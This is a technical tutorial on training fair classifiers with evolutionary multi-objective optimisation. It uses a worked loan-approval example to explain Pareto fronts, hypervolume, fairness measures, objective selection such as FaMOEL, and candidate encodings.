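# Training fair classifiers with evolutionary multi-objective optimisation, and comparing the results by Pareto front and hypervolume

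## Why train a set of classifiers instead of one

Evolutionary multi-objective optimisation is a family of search methods for problems with conflicting goals. In fair machine learning, researchers use these methods to train a set of classifiers, some more accurate and some less biased, and a person then picks one. Ordinary training returns a single classifier, and whoever sets up the training fixes its compromise between accuracy and bias in advance. Most studies compare sets by their hypervolume, a single number that measures how large a region of possible results a set improves on.

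### Errors and groups

A binary classifier takes the data on a case and returns one of two answers. For example, a bank might use one to predict from an applicant's income, debts and payment history whether they will repay a loan or default. The bank approves the loan if the classifier predicts repayment and refuses it otherwise.

The confusion matrix is a table that counts the four possible results of a prediction on test cases with known outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an approved applicant who repays, and a false positive (FP) is an approved applicant who defaults. A false negative (FN) is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative (TN) is a refused applicant who would have defaulted. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), and error is one minus accuracy.

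We can check for bias by splitting this table by a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that defines the groups to compare. The law often specifies these attributes. US credit law covers age, race, colour, religion, national origin, sex and marital status, according to the National Consumer Law Center's commentary *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The following invented example has 1,000 applicants in two equal groups.

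| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (TP) | 260 | 160 |
| Approved, defaults (FP) | 40 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid (FN) | 30 | 40 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (TN) | 170 | 260 |
| Approval rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| False negative rate, FN / (FN + TP) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The classifier gets 150 of the 1,000 cases wrong, so its error is 0.15. It approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, a gap of 0.20. For more than two groups, *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates. Other gaps can be calculated from the same table, and they can differ. Good borrowers in group 2 are twice as likely to be refused as those in group 1, while bad borrowers in group 1 are more likely to get a loan they won't repay.

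Accuracy and fairness conflict in the table because 58% of applicants in group 1 would repay, compared with 40% in group 2. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have an approval gap of 0.18, and making approval rates equal would require at least 90 wrong decisions.

The legal meaning of an approval gap depends on the place and the year. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit rules and stated that the credit law does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for unequal effects without intent (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). A lender may still want a small gap, but under this rule a gap alone doesn't breach the credit law.

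### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose the bank has trained four models and measured each one's error and approval gap. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Error | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.12 |

We can make some of these comparisons without deciding how much fairness is worth. B has both a lower error and a smaller gap than D, so nobody who cares about only these two numbers should pick D. The general rule is called dominance. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) defines a vector of objective values y as dominating another vector z if yᵢ ≤ zᵢ for every objective i and yⱼ < zⱼ for at least one objective j.

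B dominates D, but in every other pair in the table, neither model dominates the other. A is more accurate than B but has twice the gap. C has the smallest gap and the highest error. The Pareto front is the set of objective values of the models that no other available model dominates, which here are A, B and C.

The front depends on which models are available. If the bank had never found B, D would be on the front, because A has a lower error than D but a larger gap, and C has a smaller gap but a higher error. Nobody knows the true front of a real problem, since that would mean knowing the best results any model could reach, so studies report approximations. *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) shows one for a finance dataset, with accuracy on one axis and the approval-rate gap on the other, and leaves the choice of a point to a domain expert.

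Checking for dominance does not remove every useless model. A classifier that refuses everyone has a gap of exactly zero. Its error on the 1,000 applicants above would be 0.49, but none of A, B and C dominates it. The four-model example leaves this classifier out. La Cava and Moore (2020), in *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers*, warn that such trivial solutions will easily stay in a search unless someone removes them.

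### The trouble with a weighted sum

The obvious alternative is to fold the two objectives into one and train as usual. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that many popular methods for fair training do this. They minimise

error + λ × unfairness,

where λ is a positive number that sets the price of unfairness in units of error. The approach has a real merit: its best solution is never a dominated one. If some other model were at least as good on both objectives and better on one, that model would have the smaller sum.

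But somebody has to choose λ. In the example, A has the lowest sum when λ is below 0.3, B when it is between 0.3 and about 1.17, and C above that. Moving λ from 0.29 to 0.31 halves the approval gap, while moving it from 0.31 to 1.16 changes nothing. A bank can't know these thresholds before it has seen the models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Unfairness via Evolutionary Multi-objective Ensemble Learning*, describe the same problem in real training, where the weights are hard to determine and a slight difference between them can produce a very different model.

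Each run also yields just one model. One can repeat the training with many values of λ, which is tolerable with a single fairness measure, but the number of runs multiplies with every measure added. A grid of ten values per weight takes ten runs for one fairness measure and a thousand for three. Emmerich and Deutz describe the underlying difference as when the decision maker states preferences, which is before the optimisation (*a priori*) with a weighted sum and after it (*a posteriori*) with a front, having seen how much each concession on one objective improves the others.

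A weighted sum can also miss some models on a front, whatever the weights. With B removed again, the front consists of A, D and C. D has a lower sum than A only if λ is above 0.875, and a lower sum than C only if λ is below 0.375. No λ meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects D, even though no other model dominates it. On a plot, D lies above the straight line from A to C, where the front bulges away from the ideal corner, and a front with such a bulge is called non-convex. When the whole front has this shape, the weighted sum reaches only the solutions at its two ends, according to *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024).

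The solutions that a weighted sum misses can matter. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), which studies fairness in both the decisions a policy makes and their outcomes, constructs a small example with three Pareto-optimal policies. The weighted sum finds two of them but misses the one with the highest value.

It is less clear how often real fairness problems have non-convex fronts. Wei and Niethammer say only that the front "may well be" non-convex. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) shows that weighted sums can get arbitrarily close to every point of the front if the objectives are the losses of the separate groups and each loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature everywhere). Some simple models with smooth losses meet this condition, but the objectives in the loan example don't, because an error rate and an approval gap are both calculated from counts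 of decisions and neither is a convex function of a model's parameters.

Wei and Niethammer fix this problem without evolution by replacing the sum with Chebyshev scalarisation, which takes each objective's distance from its best attainable value, multiplies it by a weight and minimises the largest result. Among A, C and D, the lowest error is 0.15 and the smallest gap is 0.04. With equal weights, A scores 0.16, C scores 0.10 and D scores 0.08, so the method selects D. With suitable weights, it can reach any point on any front. It still needs one training run per setting of the weights, and Wei and Niethammer, who optimised one fairness measure at a time, found the weights hard to space because evenly spread ones often give models that clump together on the front.

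Non-convexity is a good reason to avoid the plain weighted sum, but a fairly weak reason to choose evolution in particular. The stronger reasons to choose evolution are the number of training runs and the form of the fairness measures.

### What an evolutionary search adds

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, here classifiers or recipes for training them. In each round it makes new candidates by combining existing ones (crossover) and changing them at random (mutation), scores old and new candidates on the objectives, and keeps the better ones. Emmerich and Deutz date the idea to the 1960s and the first versions for several objectives to the 1990s. One run of a multi-objective version produces many models with different compromises between the objectives. NSGA-II, which most of the fairness studies below use, ranks candidates by dominance and breaks ties in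 favour of isolated ones, so the population spreads along the front as it improves.

The other advantage of evolutionary search is that it needs no gradient. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to a model's parameters would improve an objective fastest, and neural networks learn by following it. Most fairness measures don't have a useful gradient. The approval rate of group 2, which has 500 members, changes by 0.002 each time an applicant crosses the classifier's approval threshold. A tiny change to the parameters usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters.

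Gradient-based training avoids this problem by using a smooth substitute for the measure. Zhang and colleagues list several, including a ramp-shaped loss and a second model that learns to detect unfairness in the first. But a substitute can improve when the real measure doesn't. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need one because it only has to compute the real measure for each candidate and compare the results.

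The drawback of evolutionary search is the computation it needs, because every candidate in every round must be trained or at least scored. La Cava and Moore estimated that their evolutionary runs needed roughly 50 times as much model training as the game-theoretic method they compared against. Fairness work in deep learning still mostly uses weighted sums trained by gradient, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes to evolutionary methods scaling poorly to large neural networks. Most of the evolutionary studies use tabular data about people and fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about anything larger.

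### Where the approach came from

La Cava and Moore (2020) used genetic programming, which evolves small programs, to compute features for a logistic regression. They cite a 2017 paper by Quadrianto and Sharmanska as an earlier use of evolutionary multi-objective optimisation for fairness. One of their methods used NSGA-II with a single fairness measure as an objective. Across four datasets, with 50 repeats on each, all the genetic programming variants had a higher median hypervolume than a game-theoretic method, but the best-ranked variant returned its initial random population without evolving it.

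The next step was to evolve the learning algorithm's settings without changing the algorithm itself. In *How fair can we go in machine learning?*, Valdivia, Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas (2021) used NSGA-II to tune five hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree) for logistic regression and for decision trees. They optimised accuracy and one fairness measure on five datasets, and concluded that classifiers could become fairer with a small loss of accuracy. The method works with any classifier because the search changes only the settings.

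Later in 2021, Zhang, Liu and colleagues optimised accuracy together with two conflicting fairness measures in *Fairer Machine Learning Through Multi-objective Evolutionary Learning*. They wrote that no one had considered multiple measures simultaneously, but this claim was too strong. Their own 2022 paper cites earlier work that combined two measures in a weighted sum, as well as a study by Geden and Andrews that applied many-objective evolutionary methods to hiring. In the 2022 paper, they evolved neural networks on eight datasets to optimise accuracy and up to eight fairness measures, and briefly trained each new network in the ordinary way. The resulting models also did well on eight further measures that were not used in training.

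Few others have optimised several fairness measures at once. Saini and colleagues, who evolve the weights that training gives to different kinds of applicant, optimise one fairness measure per run, and found that the benefit depended strongly on which measure they chose. *GESD* (2026) has three objectives, but only one is a fairness measure in the usual sense; the others are a predictive score and a gap between groups in how the model's decisions can be explained. d'Alosio and Moussa optimise only accuracy and the approval-rate gap, and say they left out further measures to avoid complicating the search.

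## Choosing which fairness measures to optimise

An evolutionary search optimises only the objectives it is given, so the choice of fairness measures largely determines which classifiers reach the Pareto front. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) counts 45 fairness measures in IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit and 16 in each of two other toolkits. Yet only 13 of the 60 recent papers it reviewed used more than five measures to evaluate a method.

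### Six common measures

Let y be the true outcome (1 if an applicant would repay) and ŷ the prediction (1 if the bank approves). The values below come from the loan example with 1,000 applicants, where group 1 is the favoured group.

d'Alosio and Moussa report three differences between groups. Statistical parity difference compares approval rates:

SPD = P(ŷ = 1 | group 2) − P(ŷ = 1 | group 1) = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20

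Equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), which here means the share of good borrowers who get a loan:

EOD = TPR₂ − TPR₁ = 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10

Average odds difference brings in the false positive rate (FPR) as well, the share of bad borrowers who get a loan:

AOD = ½ [(FPR₂ − FPR₁) + (TPR₂ − TPR₁)] = ½ [−0.06 − 0.10] = −0.08

The two gaps in AOD can cancel out. If group 2 had an FPR 0.10 higher and a TPR 0.10 lower than group 1, AOD would be zero, even though the bank would make more mistakes of both kinds about group 2. Taking the absolute value of each gap before averaging avoids this. Toolkits offer both versions under similar names, so it is worth checking which one the code computes.

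Subgroup false negative fairness works for any number of groups. Saini and colleagues define it as

SFN = max over groups G of α(G) × β(G)

where β(G) is the absolute difference between the false negative rate in G and the overall one, and α(G) is a weight, the probability of a positive label in the group. Their wording fits two readings of α: the share of all applicants who belong to G and would repay, or the share of G who would repay. The loan example scores 0.011 on the first reading and 0.023 on the second, so a study should state which it used. On the first reading, small groups count for little. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 applicants are good borrowers from a small minority, and the bank refuses them 50 percentage points more often than good borrowers overall. Their contribution is only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

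The last two measures borrow an index of inequality from economics, the generalised entropy index. In their 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues give each person i a benefit

bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1

which is 0 for a good borrower whom the bank refuses, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a bad borrower who gets a loan. Individual unfairness is the inequality of these benefits across all n people, and group unfairness is the inequality between the group averages:

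f_I = 1 / (nα(α − 1)) × Σᵢ [(bᵢ / μ)^α − 1]

f_G = 1 / (nα(α − 1)) × Σ_g n_g [(μ_g / μ)^α − 1]

Here μ is the average benefit, μ_g the average in group g, n_g the size of that group, and α a positive constant other than 1, unrelated to the weight in SFN. With α = 2, the loan example has an individual unfairness of 0.073 and a group unfairness of 0.00005. The group unfairness is so small because the two groups have almost equal average benefits, 1.02 and 1.00. In group 2, the 40 wrongful refusals offset the 40 bad loans. A classifier can therefore have an approval gap of 0.20 and almost no group unfairness by the entropy measure.

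### Turning a measure into an objective

Minimising a signed gap would be a mistake. An EOD of −0.10 is lower than an EOD of 0, so the search would keep pushing group 2 down. Zhang and colleagues minimise the absolute value of each difference instead. Some measures are ratios between the groups' rates, with an ideal value of 1, and for a ratio r they minimise

1 − min(r, 1/r)

In the loan example, the ratio of approval rates is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, which converts to 0.33. Swapping the groups gives the same result. Zhang, Liu and Yao (2024), in *Fairness-aware Multiobjective Evolutionary Learning*, apply the same two rules to a longer list of 25 fairness measures. The entropy measures need no conversion because they are never negative and 0 is already best.

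The difference and the ratio of the same two rates can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model wrongly refuses 1% of good borrowers in group 1 and 2% in group 2, and another wrongly refuses 40% and 50%. The first model scores better on the difference (0.01 against 0.10). The second scores better on the ratio objective, which is one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger (0.20 against 0.50), even though it wrongly refuses far more good borrowers in both groups. Ratios are therefore risky objectives wherever rates can get close to zero. The ratio is also undefined when both rates are zero, so the code needs an explicit rule for that case. Scoring it as perfectly fair would reward some very bad classifiers.

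### Measures that conflict and measures that move together

*Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh, 2021) sorts most group measures into three families. Independence, which includes statistical parity, requires that predictions don't depend on the group. Separation, which includes equal opportunity and average odds, requires this only among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency requires that true outcomes don't differ by group among people with the same prediction, for example that approved applicants default equally often in each group.

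These families conflict when base rates differ, as in the loan example, where 58% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would repay. Suppose a classifier approves 85% of good borrowers and 15% of bad ones in both groups. Its EOD and AOD are zero, but it approves 56% of group 1 and 43% of group 2. Among the people it approves, 11% of group 1 and 21% of group 2 default. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) warns that if base rates differ, a classifier with equal error rates will have scores that are not calibrated across groups, so the same score can stand for different risks.

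Individual and group unfairness can also diverge. Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on eight datasets with three objectives: the two entropy measures and cross-entropy, a smooth loss that stands in for error. They then repeated the search, leaving out each fairness objective in turn. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, the hypervolume over all three objectives was 0.136 with the full set, 0.076 without group unfairness and 0.045 without individual unfairness. The full set scored higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons across the eight datasets and tied in the other. This scoring favours the full set because it includes the objective that the other searches left out, but the results still show that improving one fairness measure doesn't automatically improve the other.

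Other measures are equivalent. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the gap in one always equals the gap in the other. Finding less obvious overlaps requires data. Anahideh and colleagues sample many classifiers, discard the inaccurate ones, compute every fairness measure for each of the rest and correlate the results. They repeat this 30 times and average the correlations, then look for a small set of measures, each representing others that correlate highly with it. Majumder and colleagues cluster 26 measures into seven groups, using seven datasets. They advise deciding what type of fairness is desirable, finding the matching clusters and testing one measure from each. Neither study trains classifiers by evolution.

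D'Alosio and Moussa's method, FairRF, optimises only the approval gap, but they also report other fairness measures. Compared with an ordinary random forest, the average model on FairRF's fronts had a smaller approval gap in seven of their eight scenarios and the same gap in the other. The equal opportunity gap shrank in six scenarios and grew in two. With sex as the protected attribute in a census income dataset, the approval gap fell from 0.191 to 0.164 while the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.080 to 0.094. Because optimising the approval gap can widen the equal opportunity gap, a team that needs equal opportunity should optimise it directly.

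When fairness measures conflict, which one matters more depends on how the classifier will be used, so correlations can't settle the choice. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) offers a flowchart with twelve criteria, including whether base rates are equal and whether false positives or false negatives matter more. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* suggests statistical parity for hiring that requires equal selection rates, and equalised odds for risk assessments. It also notes that statistical parity needs no observed outcomes. This is a big practical advantage for lenders, who never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

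### Good scores that help nobody

The table below compares the loan classifier with two useless ones, using α = 2 for the entropy measures and the first reading of SFN.

| | Loan classifier | Refuses everybody | Approves everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Approval gap | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average odds gap | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| SFN | 0.011 | 0 | 0 |
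| Individual unfairness | 0.073 | 0.480 | 0.055 |
| Group unfairness | 0.00005 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

A bank that lends to no one scores perfectly on four of the six fairness measures. Adding more measures of this kind doesn't rule out this useless classifier, because it scores perfectly on all of them at once. The entropy measures get worse when the bank refuses everybody, since benefits then depend on who deserved a loan. But approving everybody gives a better individual unfairness score than the real classifier's, because it leaves no one with a benefit of zero and raises the average benefit.

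This loophole affects real searches. On COMPAS, the models with the lowest individual unfairness on the Pareto fronts of Zhang and colleagues (2022) had an average unfairness of 0.054 and an accuracy of 47%. The models with the lowest cross-entropy had an average unfairness of 0.104 and an accuracy of 65%. Giving every defendant the positive label would produce an unfairness of about 0.052 and an accuracy of about 45%, so the search had probably found models that do nearly the same.

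Less extreme models can also reduce measured unfairness without helping the disadvantaged group. Saini and colleagues construct an example with six people, two in group A and four in group B. At first the classifier accepts nobody in A and three people in B, so the parity gap is 0.75, and it gets four of the six cases right. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody in A and accepts only one person in B. The parity gap falls to 0.25, and accuracy stays at 0.67 because the classifier corrects one wrongful acceptance but adds one wrongful rejection. The equal opportunity gap also halves, from 1 to 0.5. Of the six measures above, only individual unfairness gets worse, rising from 0.17 to 0.25.

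Saini and colleagues suspect that this ease of improvement helps explain why the benefit of evolved weights depended on the fairness measure. Evolved weights beat both simpler weighting schemes on ten of 11 datasets when accuracy was paired with the parity gap, but on only two when it was paired with SFN. A large gain on parity may therefore partly reflect how easy parity is to game. The simplest safeguard is to record each group's approval rate and true positive rate next to every gap, which shows whether the gap closed because the worse-off group's rates rose or because the better-off group's fell.

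### What each extra objective costs

Since no single measure is safe, it is tempting to optimise all of them. The trouble is that dominance stops working. Take two random models and M independent objectives, ignoring ties. The first model is better on any one objective with probability ½, so it is better on all of them with probability (½)^M. The second has the same chance of dominating the first. The probability that either dominates the other is therefore

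2 × (½)^M = 2^(1−M)

If the objectives are independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen models dominates the other is 1/2 with two objectives, 1/256 with nine, and about 1 in 34 million with 26. A population of 100 models contains 4,950 pairs, so about 19 pairs would show dominance with nine objectives, and almost certainly none would with 26. When no model dominates another, a search that ranks candidates by dominance can separate them only by its tie-breaking rule. Some algorithms use other selection rules for many-objective problems, which reduces the difficulty but does not remove it.

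Real objectives are not independent. Dominance is more common than the formula predicts when measures rise and fall together, and rarer when they conflict. Adding an exact copy of an objective has no effect on dominance. The 25 fairness measures that Zhang, Liu and Yao use contain four pairs that are identical when there are two groups, as in all of their datasets, so at most 22 of their 26 objectives (the 25 measures and cross-entropy) are distinct. Copies can still do harm, because any score that adds up distances or volumes counts the same measure twice.

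On 11 of 12 datasets in their experiments, the search that optimised all 26 objectives ended up further from the best known front than the search that optimised a changing subset. The models from the 26-objective search were more spread out on all 12 datasets, but models far from the front have more room to spread.

### Training on a fixed subset

One remedy is to optimise a few measures that represent the rest. Zhang and colleagues (2022) considered 16 measures and used the eight that an earlier correlation study on four datasets had found representative. For example, the gap in false positive rates represented statistical parity and equal opportunity, among others. They optimised these eight together with cross-entropy on 15 datasets, with 30 trials on each. They tracked hypervolume on test data separately for the eight optimised measures, the other eight, and all 16, including cross-entropy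 each time.

The hypervolume over the unused measures rose during training on 12 of the 15 datasets. The exceptions were Student, Performance and IBM, where the hypervolume over the trained measures didn't rise either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused this on Student, which is a small dataset. On four other datasets, the hypervolume rose over each half of the measures but fell over all 16 together, and they leave this result to future work. Different models may have been improving on different halves, with few doing well on both.

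This test is less demanding than it sounds, because most of the unused measures were closely related to the trained ones. "Equal opportunity" is identical to the gap in false negative rates, which was a trained measure, and "equalised odds" is the average of two trained measures. Four more use the same error rates as a trained measure, but take a difference instead of a ratio or the reverse. Only statistical parity and disparate impact (the ratio of approval rates) use a rate that no trained measure compared directly. The experiment therefore supports dropping near-duplicates, but gives much weaker evidence that a search will improve kinds of fairness it never optimised.

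### Re-choosing the subset during training

Another problem with a fixed subset is that the correlations between measures change during the search. On a dataset about drug use, Zhang, Liu and Yao found that the gap in false omission rates (the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, in the loan example) correlated positively with most of the entropy measures in the first generation of the search and negatively by the fiftieth. Their algorithm, FaMOEL, therefore chooses the objectives again in every generation.

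FaMOEL starts with a warm-up, optimising all 26 objectives until the tenth generation. In every generation, including the warm-up, it computes a 26 × 26 matrix of correlations between the objectives across the current population. The correlations range from −1 to 1 and come from an entropy-based measure that also detects non-linear relationships. From the tenth generation on, FaMOEL averages the last ten matrices and uses the result to choose a subset of the objectives. The following invented matrix with four objectives shows how.

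| | Error | Approval gap | Approval ratio | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Approval gap | −0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Approval ratio | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |

The algorithm adds up the negative entries for each objective and picks the one with the most conflict, here error, at −0.9. It then deletes every remaining objective whose correlation with error exceeds a threshold of 0.22, which in this case removes nothing. The approval gap comes next, at −0.6, and the approval ratio drops out because it correlates with the gap at 0.9. Only the equal opportunity gap is left, so the search uses three of the four objectives to select models in this generation. (If the matrix has no negative entries, the algorithm picks the objective with the largest total correlation instead.)

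Zhang, Liu and Yao tested FaMOEL on 12 datasets with small neural networks, running 50 trials of 100 generations on each. They compared it with one method that optimised all 26 objectives throughout, and another that optimised cross-entropy and a fixed set of six fairness measures, one from each of the six clusters they cite from Majumder and colleagues. They scored each method by its hypervolume over all 26 objectives.

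| FaMOEL against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 objectives | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Fixed subset | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The results in the second row differ between the seven datasets used to form the six clusters and the other five. On the first seven, FaMOEL won on two, tied on three and lost on two, so re-choosing the objectives brought no clear advantage. On the five new datasets, it won on four and tied on one. Much of its benefit seems to come from not having to reuse a subset chosen on other data. But FaMOEL also did better overall than fixed subsets chosen for each dataset. When Zhang, Liu and Yao fixed the objectives that FaMOEL had selected most often on each dataset, FaMOEL won on seven datasets, tied on four and lost on one.

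The threshold deserves some caution. They chose 0.22 after a fine-grained search on the two of the 12 test datasets that were most sensitive to it, and they note that the best value varies between datasets. The gains are also modest. On LSAT, a dataset about law students, the hypervolume was 75.6 for FaMOEL, 72.9 for the fixed subset and 67.0 for all 26 objectives. A hypervolume in 26 dimensions is also hard to interpret.

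A bigger problem in practice is that FaMOEL can drop any of the 26 objectives, including the one the user cares about most. Statistical parity was among the most frequently selected objectives on only four of the 12 datasets, and even cross-entropy was missing from that list on two. Anyone with a legal or contractual duty to control a particular measure should keep it as a permanent objective and let the algorithm choose only among the others.

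Several more recent studies, such as *GESD*, avoid the problem by choosing one or two measures by hand. Choosing by hand seems the better starting point for most applied studies, which can optimise two or three justifiable measures from families that conflict and report the rest without optimising them.

### Intersectional groups

All of these measures need a definition of the groups, and using one protected attribute at a time can hide bias. Suppose a bank approves 60% of older women and younger men but 40% of younger women and older men, and the four groups are equally large. It then approves 50% of women and 50% of men, and the same share of older and younger applicants. The gap in approval rates is zero for both sex and age, but reaches 0.20 between the intersectional groups.

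Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025), in *APFEx*, define these groups as all combinations of the protected attributes' values. They train by gradient, with smooth approximations of the gaps, and pose the problem as one prediction loss against one fairness loss over all the combinations, although a note in the paper counts one fairness objective per attribute. An evolutionary search can use the exact gaps instead. d'Alosio and Moussa evaluate their models with two intersectional versions of each measure. The worst-case version takes the difference between the extremes, which for statistical parity is

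WCS-SPD = max over s of P(ŷ = 1 | s) − min over s of P(ŷ = 1 | s)

where s runs over the intersectional groups. The average version, as printed, is

AVG-SPD = Σₛ P(ŷ = 1 | s) / (number of groups)

This formula averages approval rates rather than gaps. The bank above would score 0.50, the same as a bank that approved half of every group, and a bank that refused everybody would get a perfect 0. A measure of unfairness has to average gaps, such as each group's distance from the overall approval rate. For the bank above, that average is 0.10.

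Averaging across groups can understate how badly a single group is treated. So can the variance across groups, which *GESD* uses when there are more than two. If nine equally large groups have an approval rate of 0.6 and a tenth has 0.2, the worst-case gap is 0.40, but the average distance from the overall rate is only 0.07 and the variance 0.014. The worst-case measure is the safer objective if the aim is to protect every group.

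The worst-case gap is also the noisier measure, because it compares only the highest and lowest rates, and small groups can have extreme rates by chance. D'Alosio and Moussa set aside 200 of the 1,000 people in the German credit dataset to score candidates during the search. Splitting these 200 by sex and age leaves an average of 50 per group. Even if a classifier's true approval rate were 50% in all four groups, the expected worst-case gap with 50 people in each would be about 0.15. Measures that count only good borrowers are based on even fewer people, and the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Zhang and colleagues (2022) had 16 groups on LSAT from gender and race alone. Mondal and colleagues point to Bayesian methods for estimating fairness in sparse subgroups, though these measure bias without training a fairer classifier. A simpler precaution is to count the people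 in each group before the search starts and merge the groups that are too small to score.

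## Deciding what the algorithm evolves

Every evolutionary search needs an encoding, a way to write each candidate as a list of values that the algorithm can combine and change. In some fairness studies, the list describes the classifier itself, for example by giving the weights of a neural network. In others, it contains settings, such as those for a decision tree, and an ordinary learning algorithm uses them to train the classifier.

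The encoding determines which classifiers the search can find at all. It also determines most of the cost, because each candidate needs some training before the algorithm can score it. The number of models trained in one run is roughly

population size × generations × models trained per candidate

Evolving a population of 100 over 50 generations, with three models per candidate, requires training 15,000 models. At one second per model, this takes more than four hours on one processor, but a machine with more processors can train the candidates in each generation in parallel.

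### Network weights

Zhang and colleagues (2022) evolve small neural networks, most of them with one hidden layer of 64 nodes. Each candidate is a list of one network's weights and biases. With 100 input columns, 64 hidden nodes and one output, the list has 6,529 entries.

Their search with three objectives (cross-entropy, individual unfairness and group unfairness) works like this:

1. Create 100 networks with random weights and train each one briefly.
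2. Score every network on validation data, which the training doesn't use.
3. Choose promising networks as parents and produce children by crossover and mutation.
4. Train each child briefly and score it.
5. Keep the best 100 of the parents and children, and go back to step 3 until 200 generations have passed.

Crossover takes weighted averages of the parents' values. For each position in the list, the algorithm draws a random number u between 0 and 1. If the parents have the values p and q at that position, one child gets up + (1 − u)q and the other gets uq + (1 − u)p. With p = 0.8, q = −0.2 and u = 0.3, the children get 0.10 and 0.50. These averages lie between the parents' values, so crossover alone would gradually make the population less varied. Mutation counteracts this by adding to every weight a small random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005 or 0.01,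 depending on the dataset.

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a poor one, because hidden nodes have no natural order and node 5 in one network may play the same role as node 40 in the other. The partial training in step 4 is a short run of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss on batches of training data. It can repair some of the damage from averaging, and it improves a child much faster than random changes to thousands of weights would.

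A burst needs a loss with a useful gradient. Cross-entropy has one. So do the two unfairness measures, provided that the network's graded output replaces the yes-or-no prediction in the formula for each person's benefit. Zhang and colleagues therefore use all three objectives as losses. In each generation they take the best network on each loss, create a child from it and train that child on the same loss in ten bursts, storing the network after every burst as a separate candidate. This produces 30 children that are likely to be strong on one objective. The other 70 come from parents chosen on all the objectives, and each gets a burst on one of the three losses, picked at random. (The printed pseudocode creates 100 of these children, but the accompanying text implies 70.)

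Their search with nine objectives can't work this way, because its eight fairness measures are gaps and ratios of error rates, which have no useful gradient. Every burst therefore trains on cross-entropy alone. Fairness can then improve only through random variation and selection, and a burst may undo a gain in fairness by moving the child back towards accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore use much stronger mutation, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another option would be to train some bursts on a smooth substitute for a fairness measure. This is less risky than in ordinary training, because the search would still score each child on the real measure.

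Each candidate requires one burst of training and one round of scoring. A run with three objectives needs about 20,000 bursts, and a run with nine needs about 30,000 because it has a population of 300 and lasts 100 generations. A burst takes much less computation than a complete training. But crossover matches weights by position, so all candidates must have the same architecture, and the search cannot find a deeper network or a different kind of model. The search also has to store a whole population of networks, which is easy when each has 6,529 weights but impractical when each has billions.

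### Hyperparameters

Valdivia and colleagues use a much shorter list. For a decision tree, it contains the criterion for choosing splits, the maximum depth, the minimum number of cases needed to split a node, the maximum number of leaves and a class weight w between 0 and 1. Training gives positive cases the weight w and negative cases the weight 1 − w. If a bank raises w, refusing a good borrower counts as a worse error relative to approving a bad one, so the tree tends to approve more people. For logistic regression, the list contains a class weight, the strength and type of the penalty on large coefficients, and two rules for when to stop fitting. The search has one fairness objective, the gap in false positive rates.

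The search starts from the default settings. Valdivia and colleagues train one tree without limits on its size, record its depth and number of leaves, and use these as upper limits for the later candidates. This avoids some pointless settings, such as a maximum depth of 50 when the unlimited tree stops at a depth of 12.

Crossover places two children at equal distances on either side of the parents' average. If the parents have maximum depths of 4 and 10, their average is 7 and half the difference is 3. The algorithm multiplies this 3 by a random number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.6, the children are at 7 ± 1.8, which rounds to depths of 9 and 5. Mutation changes 30% of the children by shifting one of the five settings a random fraction of the distance to one end of its range.

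The crossover rule is probably printed the wrong way round, so anyone replicating the study should check it. As printed, it copies the parents unchanged whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is no greater than the crossover probability. The study sets that probability to 1, so crossover would never combine the parents.

Each candidate must be fully trained once, so a population of 50 over 300 generations requires 15,000 trainings per run. This is feasible because single decision trees and logistic regressions train quickly.

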